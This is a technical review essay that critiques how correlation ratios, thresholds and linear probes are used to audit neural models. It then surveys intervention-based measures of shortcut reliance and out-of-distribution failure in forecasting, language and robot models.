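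The same effect can create false differences between subgroups. *Characteristics that modify the effect of small-quantity lipid-based nutrient supplementation*, an analysis of trials in children, calls it the "cutoff effect". If two subgroups gain the same amount of haemoglobin on average, anaemia falls more in the subgroup with more children near the cutoff. To check for this, the researchers shifted one subgroup's values to line up with the other's, kept the treatment's effect unchanged, and tested whether the subgroups still differed.

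Liu's map of environment dominance across rates and couplings needs a similar check. Even if grounding lowered $q$ by the same amount everywhere, it would remove the most environment-dominance labels at settings where $q$ started just above 1.00. Also, with three models per setting, each percentage on the map can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100.

### The error in each ratio

Liu computed every correlation from 200 trajectories. For a correlation $r$ from $n$ cases, *A Brief Note on the Standard Error of the Pearson Correlation* recommends the formula

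$$\text{SE} = \frac{1 - r^2}{\sqrt{n-3}} .$$

At $r = 0.90$ and $n = 200$, the standard error is 0.0135. A 95% interval extends about 0.027 to either side, or 3% of the correlation's value, which is large compared with the 5% gap between the two thresholds. Liu does not report the correlations, so 0.90 is only an illustration. The standard error would be 0.003 at a correlation of 0.98 and 0.053 at 0.50.

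Diedenhofen and Musch (2015) point out in *cocor* that comparing two correlations requires a test of the difference between them. Finding one correlation significant and the other not does not establish that they differ. The right test also depends on whether the correlations come from the same data. Both of Liu's come from the same 200 trajectories, so a chance feature of those trajectories can move them together. The formula also depends on whether the same unit has the largest correlation with $e$ and with $s$. If it does, the two correlations share a variable; otherwise, the comparison involves four variables.

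Zou's confidence interval handles both cases. For a single unit, its lower limit for the difference $r_e - r_s$ is

$$L = r_e - r_s - \sqrt{(r_e - l_e)^2 + (u_s - r_s)^2 - 2c\,(r_e - l_e)(u_s - r_s)} .$$

Here $l_e$ is the lower confidence limit of $r_e$, $u_s$ is the upper confidence limit of $r_s$, and $c$ is the correlation between the errors of the two estimates. The upper limit has a matching form. The documentation for *Compare two overlapping correlations based on dependent groups*, a function in Diedenhofen and Musch's software, gives the formula for $c$, and this formula requires the correlation between $s$ and $e$.

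Suppose a unit has a correlation of 0.90 with the force and 0.88 with the position, and $s$ and $e$ have a correlation of 0.85. The ratio is 1.023, so the model counts as environment-dominant under Liu's rule. The error correlation $c$ is 0.49, and with 200 trajectories the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.010 to 0.052. Because the interval includes zero, this sample is too small to show which correlation is larger. The interval would exclude zero only if the difference reached about 0.03, a ratio of 1.034. Treating the two correlations as independent would widen the interval to between −0.021 and 0.063.

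If a model's true correlations were both 0.90, sampling error alone would make $q$ vary between about 0.97 and 1.03 from one set of trajectories to the next. That spread is as wide as the range in which Liu's ratios concentrate, so many of the individual labels may be close to random. But independent errors of this kind would move both groups' percentages towards 50% rather than create a gap between them, so the difference between 55% and 24% probably reflects some real difference between the groups.

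### Why the ratio stays near 1

The force pushes the oscillator, so $s$ and $e$ are themselves correlated. If a unit carries the force plus unrelated noise and has no separate information about the position, then

$$r(h, s) = r(h, e)\, r(s, e) .$$

If every unit is of this kind, $q$ equals $1/|r(s,e)|$. With a correlation of 0.95 between $s$ and $e$, $q$ would be 1.053 for a model that carried only the force and 0.95 for one that carried only the position. With a correlation of 0.96, $q$ for the force-only model would be 1.042, and the model would not be labelled environment-dominant at Liu's higher threshold, although it is as environment-dominant as a model can be.

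Correlation between $s$ and $e$ should be strongest when the coupling is strong and the force changes slowly, because the oscillator then has time to settle near the position set by the force. A fixed threshold therefore means something different at each setting in Liu's grid. An auditor could avoid this by starting test trajectories from independent values of $s$ and $e$ and reading the activations before the force has moved the oscillator far.

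The ratio will also stay near 1 if one unit in the model closely tracks the force and another closely tracks the position, because both correlations are then near their maximum of 1. This can happen even if $s$ and $e$ are unrelated. Ratios between 0.99 and 1.05 could come from either situation, and we can't tell which from the published figures.

### Taking the best of 32 units

The largest of many estimates is usually too high, because it tends to come from a unit whose error is positive. If all 32 units have a true correlation of 0.90 with the position and their errors are independent, the largest estimate will average about 0.925. If only one unit tracks the force, also with a true correlation of 0.90, its estimate is not inflated in this way and will average about 0.90.

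The bias favours whichever variable more units carry, so it does not cancel in the ratio. In this example, $q$ would average about 0.97, even though the best units for the two variables are equally good. If many units carried the force and one carried the position, $q$ would average about 1.03. The bias is smaller with real units because their errors are partly shared.

The unit most strongly correlated with a variable can also change when the auditor draws new trajectories. Zou's interval assumes that the auditor chose the units beforehand, so it is too optimistic when the auditor selects them using the same data. The auditor can instead pick the best unit for each variable on half of the trajectories and compute the two correlations on the other half. This removes the upward bias but still ignores information spread over several units. Fitting a linear probe for each variable and comparing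 their held-out scores avoids both problems.

### What a ratio leaves out

A model with correlations of 0.10 for the force and 0.09 for the position gets the same label as one with 0.90 and 0.80. The best unit accounts for 1% of the force's variance in the first model and 81% in the second. The first model's correlation of 0.10 is lower than chance would typically produce, since the largest of 32 correlations with uninformative units averages about 0.16. A third model, with 0.80 for the force and 0.90 for the position, does not get the label, even though one of its units accounts for 64% of the force's variance.

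Ratios also make differences between high correlations look small. Correlations of 0.99 and 0.95 give a ratio of 1.04, and correlations of 0.90 and 0.86 give 1.05. But in the first pair, the best unit leaves 2% of the force's variance unexplained and 10% of the position's, a fivefold difference. In the second pair, it leaves 19% and 26%. A threshold of 1.05 could miss a substantial difference, so the near-absence of labels at 1.05 does not by itself show that the difference between $s$ and $e$ is trivial. Reporting both correlations along with their ratio would settle whether it is.

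### Seeds within settings

Fisher's test treats Liu's 100 models as 100 independent trials. In fact, each group contains up to three models at each of 20 combinations of rate and coupling, with only the random seed differing between them. Models trained on the same equations will tend to get the same label, so a second seed adds less information than a new setting would. If $n$ models come in sets of $m$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between labels within a set, they carry about as much information as

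$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent models. The 51 unconstrained models average about 2.6 per setting. With $\rho = 0.5$, they would be worth about 29 independent models, and if seeds always agreed, they would be worth 20. In that extreme case, a split close to Liu's would be 11 of 20 against 5 of 20, for which Fisher's test gives $p = 0.11$.

The published difference may still be real. The same 20 settings occur in both groups, so an analysis could compare unconstrained and grounded models within each setting. If some settings favour environment dominance in both groups, this pairing would remove that variation and could make the evidence stronger than Fisher's test suggests. Checking this would require the ratio for each model, which Liu has not published.

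The settings also come from a grid Liu chose rather than a sample of a natural population of oscillators. A grid with more strong couplings might have produced a different percentage, so "55% of tasks" describes only this grid.

### The cost of splitting a scale

Replacing a number with a label discards information. MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues (2002), in *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables*, calculated the loss for two normally distributed variables. Splitting one at its median multiplies their correlation by 0.798 and their shared variance by 0.637. For a test of whether the correlation is zero, this is like discarding about 36% of the sample. Altman and Royston (2006), in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, put the loss at about a third of the data.

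In one simulated sample of 50 people, a correlation of 0.30 with $p = 0.03$ became 0.21 with $p = 0.15$ after a median split. A split loses more information the further the threshold is from the middle. By MacCallum and colleagues' formula, a cut that leaves 2% of cases on one side, as Liu's higher threshold does for the unconstrained models, keeps about 12% of the shared variance. Snapinn and Jiang calculated that a trial needing 84 patients per group to compare averages would need 133 with a central threshold and 689 with a threshold two standard deviations from the center.

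Splitting can strengthen a result by chance. This happened in 24% of samples in MacCallum and colleagues' simulations with a true correlation of 0.30 and 50 cases. Researchers who try several thresholds and report the most convincing one take advantage of these chance increases. Altman and Royston warn that this exaggerates the difference between groups and makes the confidence interval too narrow.

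According to MacCallum and colleagues, researchers have to test whether cases really fall into two types before using that common defence of splitting them. For example, they can check whether a mixture of two distributions fits the data better than one. MacCallum and colleagues add that a median split is not such a test. Environment-dominant encoders could be a real type if the distribution of $q$ had two separate peaks, but Liu describes a single narrow range. The label then separates models with nearly equal ratios, such as 0.999 and 1.001, while grouping the model at 1.001 with one at 1.05.

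### When someone needs a yes or no

A company must either release a model or withhold it. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)* accepts that decisions may require categories but says that statistical analysis does not. An auditor can therefore keep the measurements on a continuous scale throughout the analysis and apply a threshold only at the end.

The auditor should fix that threshold before seeing the results. Altman (1991), in *Categorising continuous variables*, objected to a method that derived its cutoffs from the data. *Cumulative Frameworks as a Pragmatic Alternative to Multivariable Modeling*, a study of a coronary care unit, argues for fixed thresholds on practical grounds, because they can make a scoring system more reproducible and easier to use, and because a model that uses the full scale may be unstable when there are few outcomes to learn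 from.

The threshold should also reflect the costs of being wrong. Let $P$ be the probability that a model with a given score will fail in use, $C_r$ the cost of releasing a model that fails, and $C_h$ the cost of holding back one that would have worked. Release has an expected cost of $P C_r$ and holding back has one of $(1-P)C_h$, so it is better to hold the model back when

$$P > \frac{C_h}{C_h + C_r} .$$

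If a bad release is nine times as bad as a needless delay, releasing a model is justified only when its chance of failure is below 10%. Turning this limit into a threshold for $q$ requires data on how often models fail at each value of $q$. Liu's threshold of 1.00 isn't based on such data. It is the value at which two correlations are equal, and a grounded model may correctly have a higher ratio when the force strongly affects the position.

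Scores too close to the threshold need a third outcome, "undecided". Exercise research shows how much the treatment of borderline cases can matter. *A Systematic Review Examining the Approaches Used to Estimate Interindividual Differences* collected 614 response rates from 116 studies. The average rate was 71% where any improvement above zero counted as a response, 51% where the threshold allowed for either measurement error or the smallest worthwhile change, and 45% where it allowed for both. The rates come from different studies, so the choice of threshold may not explain the whole difference.

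The auditor can compute a confidence interval for an encoder's score, hold the model back if the whole interval lies above the threshold, and pass it if the whole interval lies below. If the interval contains the threshold, the auditor collects more data, which is easy to generate in a simulation. Using 5,000 trajectories instead of 200 would reduce the standard error of a correlation of 0.90 from 0.0135 to 0.0027.

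### Analyses that keep the scale

The most direct alternative to counting labels is to show every model's value. Liu plots each model's $q$ against its degradation ratio, but the only significance test on the probe results compares label counts. Plotting the full distribution also shows differences that averages can hide. Snapinn and Jiang describe two groups with equal averages, one of which has a wider spread and therefore more cases above a high threshold. In a safety audit, those extreme cases might matter more than the average.

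A threshold sweep plots the percentage of models in each group that fall above each possible threshold. The table for the invented groups gives these percentages at five thresholds. If one group's percentage stays well above the other's over a wide range of thresholds, the conclusion does not depend on the choice of threshold. The sweep should not be used to find the threshold with the largest gap.

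An analyst could estimate the size of the difference by averaging $q$ over the seeds at each setting and subtracting the grounded average from the unconstrained one. Suppose the 20 differences average 0.008, with a standard deviation of 0.012. The 95% interval for the average difference is then 0.002 to 0.014, so unconstrained training raises the ratio in this example, but only slightly.

An equivalence test checks whether a difference is too small to matter. The analyst chooses a margin, say 0.02, and checks whether the 90% interval lies entirely between −0.02 and 0.02. In the example, that interval runs from 0.003 to 0.013, so the groups are equivalent by this standard, even though they differ reliably. These findings are compatible because a difference can be real but smaller than the margin. A high $p$-value from Fisher's test, such as the one at a threshold of 1.05, cannot establish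 equivalence.

A multilevel model does the same job when some seeds are missing or the difference varies between settings. For seed $i$ at setting $k$, let $g$ be 1 for an unconstrained model and 0 for a grounded one:

$$q_{kgi} = \mu + \delta g + u_k + v_k g + \varepsilon_{kgi} .$$

Here $\delta$ is the average effect of unconstrained training, $u_k$ is how far setting $k$ raises or lowers $q$ in both groups, $v_k$ is how far the effect at that setting departs from the average, and $\varepsilon_{kgi}$ is the variation between seeds. If the $v_k$ vary widely, a single figure for all settings is misleading. The analyst can then add the coupling and the force's rate to the model to find where the effect is large.

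Any bias in the measured quantity would also bias the results of all these methods. A full distribution of $q$ would still favour the variable that more units carry. The degradation ratio needs no threshold either, but the change in the noise floor could have separated Liu's two groups even if every model had forecast perfectly.

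## Which internal measurements predict failure on shifted data?

Auditors often want to predict how a model will perform on shifted data before they collect any. Measuring how the model's output responds to changes inside the model works better than measuring probe accuracy, though most of the evidence comes from small sets of models. Probe accuracy alone predicts success only when an engineer is choosing an encoder on which to train a later model.

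### Swapping one variable between two inputs

An interchange intervention replaces part of one input's activations with the values from another input and observes the output. Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, applied it to models that forecast physical systems. For a variable $\phi$, such as energy, the procedure is as follows:

1. Freeze the model, choose a layer, and fit a ridge probe for $\phi$. Scale the probe's weights to length 1 to get a direction $\hat u$.
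2. Choose a target input $s$ and a donor input $s'$, and record their activations $h(s)$ and $h(s')$.
3. Give the target the donor's value along $\hat u$, and leave every other direction alone:
$$h_{\text{new}} = h(s) + \hat u\,\big(\hat u \cdot h(s') - \hat u \cdot h(s)\big).$$
4. Run the rest of the model for one forecasting step. Record the change in the output, $\Delta g$, and the difference between the inputs, $\Delta\phi = \phi(s') - \phi(s)$.
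5. Repeat this for many pairs and compute the correlation $\tau = \text{corr}(\Delta g, \Delta\phi)$.

Suppose $\hat u = (0.6, 0.8)$, the target's activations are $(3, 1)$ and the donor's are $(1, 4)$. Their values along $\hat u$ are 2.6 and 3.8, so the swap adds 1.2 in that direction and gives $(3.72, 1.96)$. An output equal to the first activation rises from 3 to 3.72. An output with weights $(0.8, -0.6)$ stays at 1.8, because those weights are at right angles to $\hat u$. A probe would score the same for both outputs.

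Almost any large change to the activations may affect the output, so Liao and Cao repeat the procedure with a random direction and with a probe fitted to shuffled values of $\phi$. If either control gives a $\tau$ clearly different from zero, they discard the result. They forecast only one step because errors would build up in a longer forecast and obscure the effect of the swap.

In Liu's oscillator, this test would have a known right answer, because raising the force by one unit should move the next position by $\gamma \Delta t$, which is 0.05 at a coupling of 1. The model is using the force correctly if a swap along the force's direction moves its position forecast by that amount, and is probably ignoring the force if the forecast doesn't move.

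### Energy that a probe can read but the forecast does not follow

Liao and Cao report that, in several systems, a linear probe recovers a conserved quantity almost perfectly, but swapping that quantity has no consistent effect on the model's forecast. When they trained a small extra output head to produce the conserved quantity (or an equivalent) from the same frozen activations, its output changed to match the swap.

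| System | Quantity | Probe $R^2$ | $\tau$, model's forecast | $\tau$, added head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Energy | 1.00 | −0.01 | 0.97 |
| Body pulled towards a centre | Angular momentum | 0.99 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Two orbiting bodies | Energy | 0.80 | −0.02 | 0.39 |
| Poseidon-B, a pretrained fluid model | Kinetic energy | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.85 |

The last column shows that the swap can change an output that depends on the quantity. This result is not evidence about the original forecast, because a head trained to output energy has to depend on energy.

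The low values for the forecasts are not very surprising. A pendulum's position and velocity determine both its energy and its next state, so a forecaster that has them doesn't need the energy. The energy also can't change while position and velocity stay fixed, whereas an outside force or a background can.

A $\tau$ of zero can also occur when the energy affects the prediction. Suppose raising the energy makes the model predict faster motion in both swing directions. The predicted velocity then increases for swings to the right and becomes more negative for swings to the left, so the two effects cancel in the correlation. Reporting the average size of the change, or the energy of the predicted state, would reveal such an effect.

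In their summary, Liao and Cao list a probe $R^2$ of 0.99 for the energy of one further system, a wave described by 32 numbers, but this value appears to come from a network trained to output energy. The probe reached only 0.13 on the network trained to forecast the wave, so the wave does not fit the pattern of a readable quantity that goes unused.

### Twelve models in two clusters

Liao and Cao tested whether their measure, the deployment gap, predicts failure in twelve models on a task with a spurious shortcut. The gap is $\tau$ for the added head minus $\tau$ for the model's own output, and it correlated with accuracy on shifted data at 0.97. A probe could not distinguish the models, because it recovered the quantity they were supposed to use with an $R^2$ of 1.00 in all twelve.

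That correlation mostly reflects a difference between two groups of models. Six models had an accuracy of about 0.14 and a gap of about −0.13, and the other six had an accuracy of 1.00 and a gap of about 0.66. Any measurement with one value in the first group and another in the second would have a correlation near 1 with accuracy. A measurement unrelated to accuracy would have a 1 in 924 chance of ranking all six more accurate models above all six less accurate ones, so the separation is unlikely to be luck. But the experiment cannot show whether a model with a gap of 0.3 would have intermediate accuracy. Liao and Cao also do not describe the task or how training differed between the groups, so many other differences might have separated them equally well.

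This comparison used a probe for the wanted quantity. An auditor looking for spurious reliance would normally fit a probe for the shortcut instead, and that probe might have separated the two groups.

If a model uses a quantity for its own output, the second $\tau$ should be high and the gap small. In their advice to practitioners, Liao and Cao likewise treat a large gap as a sign that the model represents the quantity without using it. For the twelve models, however, they interpret a large gap as a sign that the model does use the quantity. These interpretations conflict unless Liao and Cao calculated the gap differently in the twelve-model experiment.

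### The angle between two probes

Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, proposes a measure that needs no intervention. It uses two linear probes on the same layer, one for the task label with weights $w_c$ and one for the shortcut with weights $w_s$. The score is the absolute cosine of the angle between them:

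$$\frac{|w_c \cdot w_s|}{\lVert w_c \rVert \, \lVert w_s \rVert} .$$

The measure is 0 when the directions are at right angles and 1 when they lie along the same line. Singh hypothesizes that a shortcut does the most harm when its direction lines up with the task's.

Singh trained two small language models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, on data containing three shortcuts. Two were in film reviews, where either capital letters marked negative reviews or a speaker's number marked the sentiment. The third was in a task about whether one sentence implies another, where the number of words the sentences shared predicted the answer. The table shows results when 99% of training examples fitted the shortcut. The scores are approximate ranges over training, and the accuracy gap is in percentage points.

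| Shortcut | Model | Angle score | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital letters | Llama | 0.26–0.28 | 51 |
| Capital letters | Gemma | 0.31–0.34 | 39 |
| Speaker's number | Llama | 0.09–0.15 | 30 |
| Speaker's number | Gemma | 0.08–0.14 | 15 |
| Shared words | Llama | 0.10–0.15 | 15 |
| Shared words | Gemma | 0.06–0.11 | 11 |

Capital letters had both the highest scores and the largest gaps, as Singh predicts, but the rest of the table gives little support for that prediction. On Llama, the speaker's number and shared words had almost the same score, but the gap was twice as large for the speaker's number. For capital letters, Gemma had the higher score but the smaller gap.

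In a separate set of runs with 10,000 training examples, the score for the speaker's number on Llama was only 0.007. The gap was 14 points, almost as large as the 15 points for shared words, even though Singh treats this shortcut as a harmless comparison case. For capital letters, the model with the higher score again had the smaller gap, but this time that model was Llama.

The score can fail in this way because it leaves out the output layer. Suppose one activation carries the sentiment and another carries the speaker's number. The two probes are at right angles, so the score is 0. If the output layer weights the sentiment by 1 and the speaker's number by 3, this shortcut determines the answer whenever the two conflict. Retraining the last layer, as Kirichenko and colleagues did on Waterbirds, could remove this reliance without changing the score. Comparing the shortcut's direction with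 the output layer's weights would be more informative.

Singh also trained models with a penalty on this alignment. In four combinations of model and shortcut, accuracy on shortcut-free data rose by exactly 10.0 points, for example from 69.6% to 79.6%. Each accuracy figure comes from 2,000 test examples and has a sampling error of up to about one point, so four identical gains would be very unlikely. The plots of additional training runs are labeled "illustrative". These results need replication before anyone relies on them.

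### Robot policies that follow the camera angle

*When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) measured shortcuts in models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In training, each of two tasks always had its own camera viewpoint, so a model could identify the task from the viewpoint without using the instruction. The test paired one task's instruction with the other task's viewpoint.

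Their measure, the action margin, needs only the first camera frame of each crossed case. Let $h$ be the model's average activation vector for the action. Let $c_{\text{task}}$ be the average vector in training for the instructed task, and $c_{\text{cue}}$ the average for the task that the viewpoint suggests. Then

$$m = \frac{\lVert h - c_{\text{task}} \rVert - \lVert h - c_{\text{cue}} \rVert}{\lVert c_{\text{task}} - c_{\text{cue}} \rVert} .$$

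The margin is −1 if the activations match those of the instructed task and 1 if they match those of the other task. Gerigk and colleagues compared it with the shortcut rate, the share of crossed trials in which the robot attempted the task suggested by the viewpoint. Across 21 combinations of seven models and three sizes of viewpoint difference, Kendall's rank correlation between the margin and the shortcut rate was 0.83. Ignoring ties, about nine in ten pairs of combinations ranked in the same order on both measures. The 21 results are not independent, because each model appears three times and several models share most of their design.

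Measuring the action margin still requires shifted data, in the form of crossed inputs, but it doesn't require running the robot. It predicts only one kind of failure, in which the model follows the cue and attempts the wrong task. With the largest viewpoint difference, a model called SmolVLA never attempted the wrong task, but it completed the right one in only 10% of crossed trials.

Gerigk and colleagues also trained the models against a classifier that predicted the task from the image features. For the model $\pi_0$, this reduced the shortcut rate from 99% to 0% and raised success on crossed trials from 0% to 48%. Linear probes fitted after training could still identify the task from the image features.

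A second measure in the same study shows what can happen when developers train on an internal measurement. Language share compares how far the instruction and the viewpoint each move the activations along the line between the two tasks:

$$\frac{|S_{\text{language}}|}{|S_{\text{language}}| + |S_{\text{viewpoint}}|} .$$

Penalising attention to the image raised the language share above 90% in every model tested. But $\pi_0$ still followed the viewpoint in 68% of crossed trials, and a related model, $\pi_{0.5}$, did so in 79%. A high language share therefore did not guarantee that the instruction controlled the action.

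### Predicting which answers will be wrong

The measurements so far score a whole model. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, instead predicted whether a language model's individual answers were correct. Their best method, counterfactual simulation, starts from a known account of how the model solves a task. In one task, the model has to decide whether a price lies between two bounds, and it does this by comparing the price with each bound. The method has three main steps:

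1. Using questions that the model answers correctly, find the directions $Q$ in its activations that carry an intermediate result, such as whether the price is above the lower bound.
2. For a new question, copy its values in those directions into the activations for several questions that the model is known to answer correctly:
$$r = (I - Q^\top Q)\, r_{\text{known}} + Q^\top Q\, r_{\text{new}} .$$
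3. Check how often the resulting answers match those that the account of the task predicts, given the model's own answer to the new question.

If $Q$ is a single direction, the formula is the same as Liao and Cao's. If copying the intermediate result reliably produces the expected answers, the model probably computed that result properly for the new question. The third step uses the model's own answer, so it doesn't require knowing the correct one.

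Huang and colleagues compared this with the model's confidence and with a linear probe trained to predict correctness from the last token of the prompt. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so chance is 0.5. In the second task, the model chooses which of two names correctly completes a sentence.

| Method | Prices | Prices, new currency | Names | Names, new language |
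|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 | 0.856 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| Correctness probe | 0.955 | 0.627 | 0.822 | 0.607 |
| Model's confidence | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.935 | 0.767 |

The probe was the best of the three methods on ordinary price questions. When only the currency symbol changed, it fell close to chance, while counterfactual simulation lost about five points. The probe had probably learned features that correlated with correct answers in its training data but had little to do with how the model produced them. Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of ten shifts.

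This method requires prior knowledge of how the model solves the task. Its advantage was small or absent on a broad set of multiple-choice questions, where Huang and colleagues had only a very incomplete account of how the model answers them. Some early-layer activations had strong causal effects on the output but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them properly whether or not its final answer is right. The method also does not estimate how far a model's overall accuracy will fall.

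### When plain probe accuracy is enough

Dong, Tokmakov and colleagues (2026) found in *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance* that probe accuracy can predict performance well. They trained linear probes on nine pretrained image encoders to read the state of a simulated scene, including the objects' positions and shapes, the robot's joints and the lighting. They rescaled each score so that the worst encoder got 0 and the best got 1, then averaged each encoder's scores. They also trained a robot policy on each frozen encoder. The correlation between an encoder's average score and its policy's success rate ranged from 0.69 to 0.87 across four simulated settings.

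These correlations are imprecise because they come from only nine encoders. The approximate 95% interval is 0.05 to 0.93 for the lowest correlation and 0.49 to 0.97 for the highest. But in every setting, including one where the test scenes differed substantially from the training scenes, the scores predicted success better than six alternatives.

Probing succeeds here largely because the engineer needs to know whether a future policy will be able to get the information it needs, and a linear probe on frozen activations tests nearly that. The engineer chooses the encoder before the policy exists, so there is no reliance to measure yet. The probes also target quantities that a robot needs, such as where an object is. The encoders differ in how well a probe can read those quantities, unlike Liao and Cao's twelve models, which all scored 1.00.

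There is also evidence that the relation is causal. When Dong and colleagues trained five encoders to predict the scene's state while learning the robot tasks, success rates rose for all five, in one case from 68.3% to 74.0%. This supports probing for system variables, but it does not mean that a model will fail if it encodes an environment variable well. Their score included lighting, so an encoder scored higher if lighting could be read from its output.

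### Changing how strongly a model encodes an attribute

In *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI Using Shortcut Testing*, Brown and colleagues (2023) had already used a similar experiment to look for shortcuts in medical imaging models. They trained diagnostic models with an extra output that predicted an attribute such as the patient's age. By strengthening or reversing the training signal from this output, they produced models that encoded age more or less strongly, then checked whether the models' fairness across ages changed with the strength of the encoding.

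If a model becomes less fair as it encodes age more strongly, it is probably using age as a shortcut. If its fairness stays the same, making age harder to read from the model is unlikely to make it fairer. Unlike a single probe score, this test can show whether encoding age does harm, but it requires training many models. Training the additional output also changes the shared encoder, so other features may change along with the encoding of age.

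### Incomplete removal and side effects

An intervention on activations is informative only if it changes the intended variable and nothing else. Canby, Davies and colleagues tested this in BERT in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024). BERT had to choose a singular or plural verb in sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door". The grammatical number of the subject ("boy") determines the right verb, so it is the system variable. The number of the nearer noun ("keys") is an environment variable.

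They changed the model's representation of the subject's number, then used separate probes to check both variables. Let $\hat P$ be a probe's predicted probabilities after the intervention, $P$ its probabilities before, and $P^*$ the probabilities it should give if the intervention worked perfectly. With $\delta$ as the distance between two sets of probabilities, the scores for replacing one value with another are

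$$\text{completeness} = 1 - \delta(\hat P_{\text{subject}}, P^*_{\text{subject}}), \qquad \text{selectivity} = 1 - \frac{\delta(\hat P_{\text{noun}}, P_{\text{noun}})}{\delta_{\max}} .$$

Here $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest possible change in the second probe's probabilities. For deletion, $P^*$ gives singular and plural equal probability, and a scaling factor keeps completeness between 0 and 1. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so it is low if either is low. For example, an intervention that does nothing is perfectly selective but has zero reliability. The table shows results for BERT's final layer.

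| Intervention | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the value, linear method | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Replace the value, nonlinear method | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Delete directions repeatedly | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Delete the fewest directions possible | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

Deletion, the approach behind amnesic probing, did not come close to making the subject's grammatical number neutral. Canby and colleagues suggest that neutrality is the wrong aim, because no English noun is neither singular nor plural. The activations after deletion therefore don't correspond to any real sentence, and the probes that check them may also be unreliable. Replacing singular with plural avoids this problem, because a plural subject such as "boys" is an ordinary input.

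No method was reliable at every layer. The nonlinear replacements were best in the first nine layers, and the linear replacement was best in the last three. An auditor who uses one method for all layers could therefore mistake a change in the method's reliability for a change in how the model works. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same scores to other language models, including one with 8 billion parameters.

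All of these tests also require someone to name the variable first. *Representation Is Not Reliance* addresses this for image models by finding candidate shortcuts with automated concept discovery.

### Copies that a single swap misses

A model may encode the same variable in several places. If two activations encode the force and the output averages them, replacing only one moves the output half as far as replacing both. Liao and Cao saw signs of this when they varied the width of networks that had a head trained to output the pendulum's energy.

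| Hidden units | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe $R^2$ | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| $\tau$ after swapping one direction | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.19 |

The larger networks still had to use information about energy to output it, so the fall from 0.70 to 0.19 probably doesn't mean they used less. Liao and Cao conclude that the information was spread over more directions and that a single swap missed most of it. This makes $\tau$ a poor way to compare networks of different sizes.

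The value of $\tau$ also depends on how it is estimated. With a more conservative estimator, $\tau$ for the pendulum's added head was 0.17 instead of 0.97. Redundancy could in principle explain the near-zero values for the forecasts too. But when Liao and Cao swapped up to 16 directions at once in the pendulum model, the forecast still responded no more than it did to random directions.

### Replacing a cue too late

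The layer also matters, as Wang and Lu found with image classifiers. Using their pairs of images with and without a cue, such as the background, they replaced the activations at the cue's location with those from the cue-free copy, one layer at a time, and let the network finish. They measured how much of the cue's effect this removed:

$$W_l = \frac{z_c(x) - z_c^{(l)}}{z_c(x) - z_c(x^{\setminus q})},$$

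where the denominator is the cue's full effect on the score for the chosen class, and $z_c^{(l)}$ is that score after the replacement at layer $l$. If removing the cue from the image lowers the score by 4 and the replacement lowers it by 3, then $W_l$ is 0.75.

The replacement removed most of the effect in early layers. In 86% to 93% of cases, it consistently removed little beyond a certain depth. The median depth was 57% to 66% of the way through the network, depending on the dataset and architecture. By then, information about the cue had spread to other locations. In a vision transformer, for example, some of it may have reached a global token that summarises the whole image, and replacing the background's tokens would not change that summary.

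Wang and Lu kept only images in which removing the cue changed the output, so the model relied on the cue in every case. An auditor who tested only the cue's original location in a late layer would have found almost no effect and could have wrongly concluded that the model did not rely on the cue.
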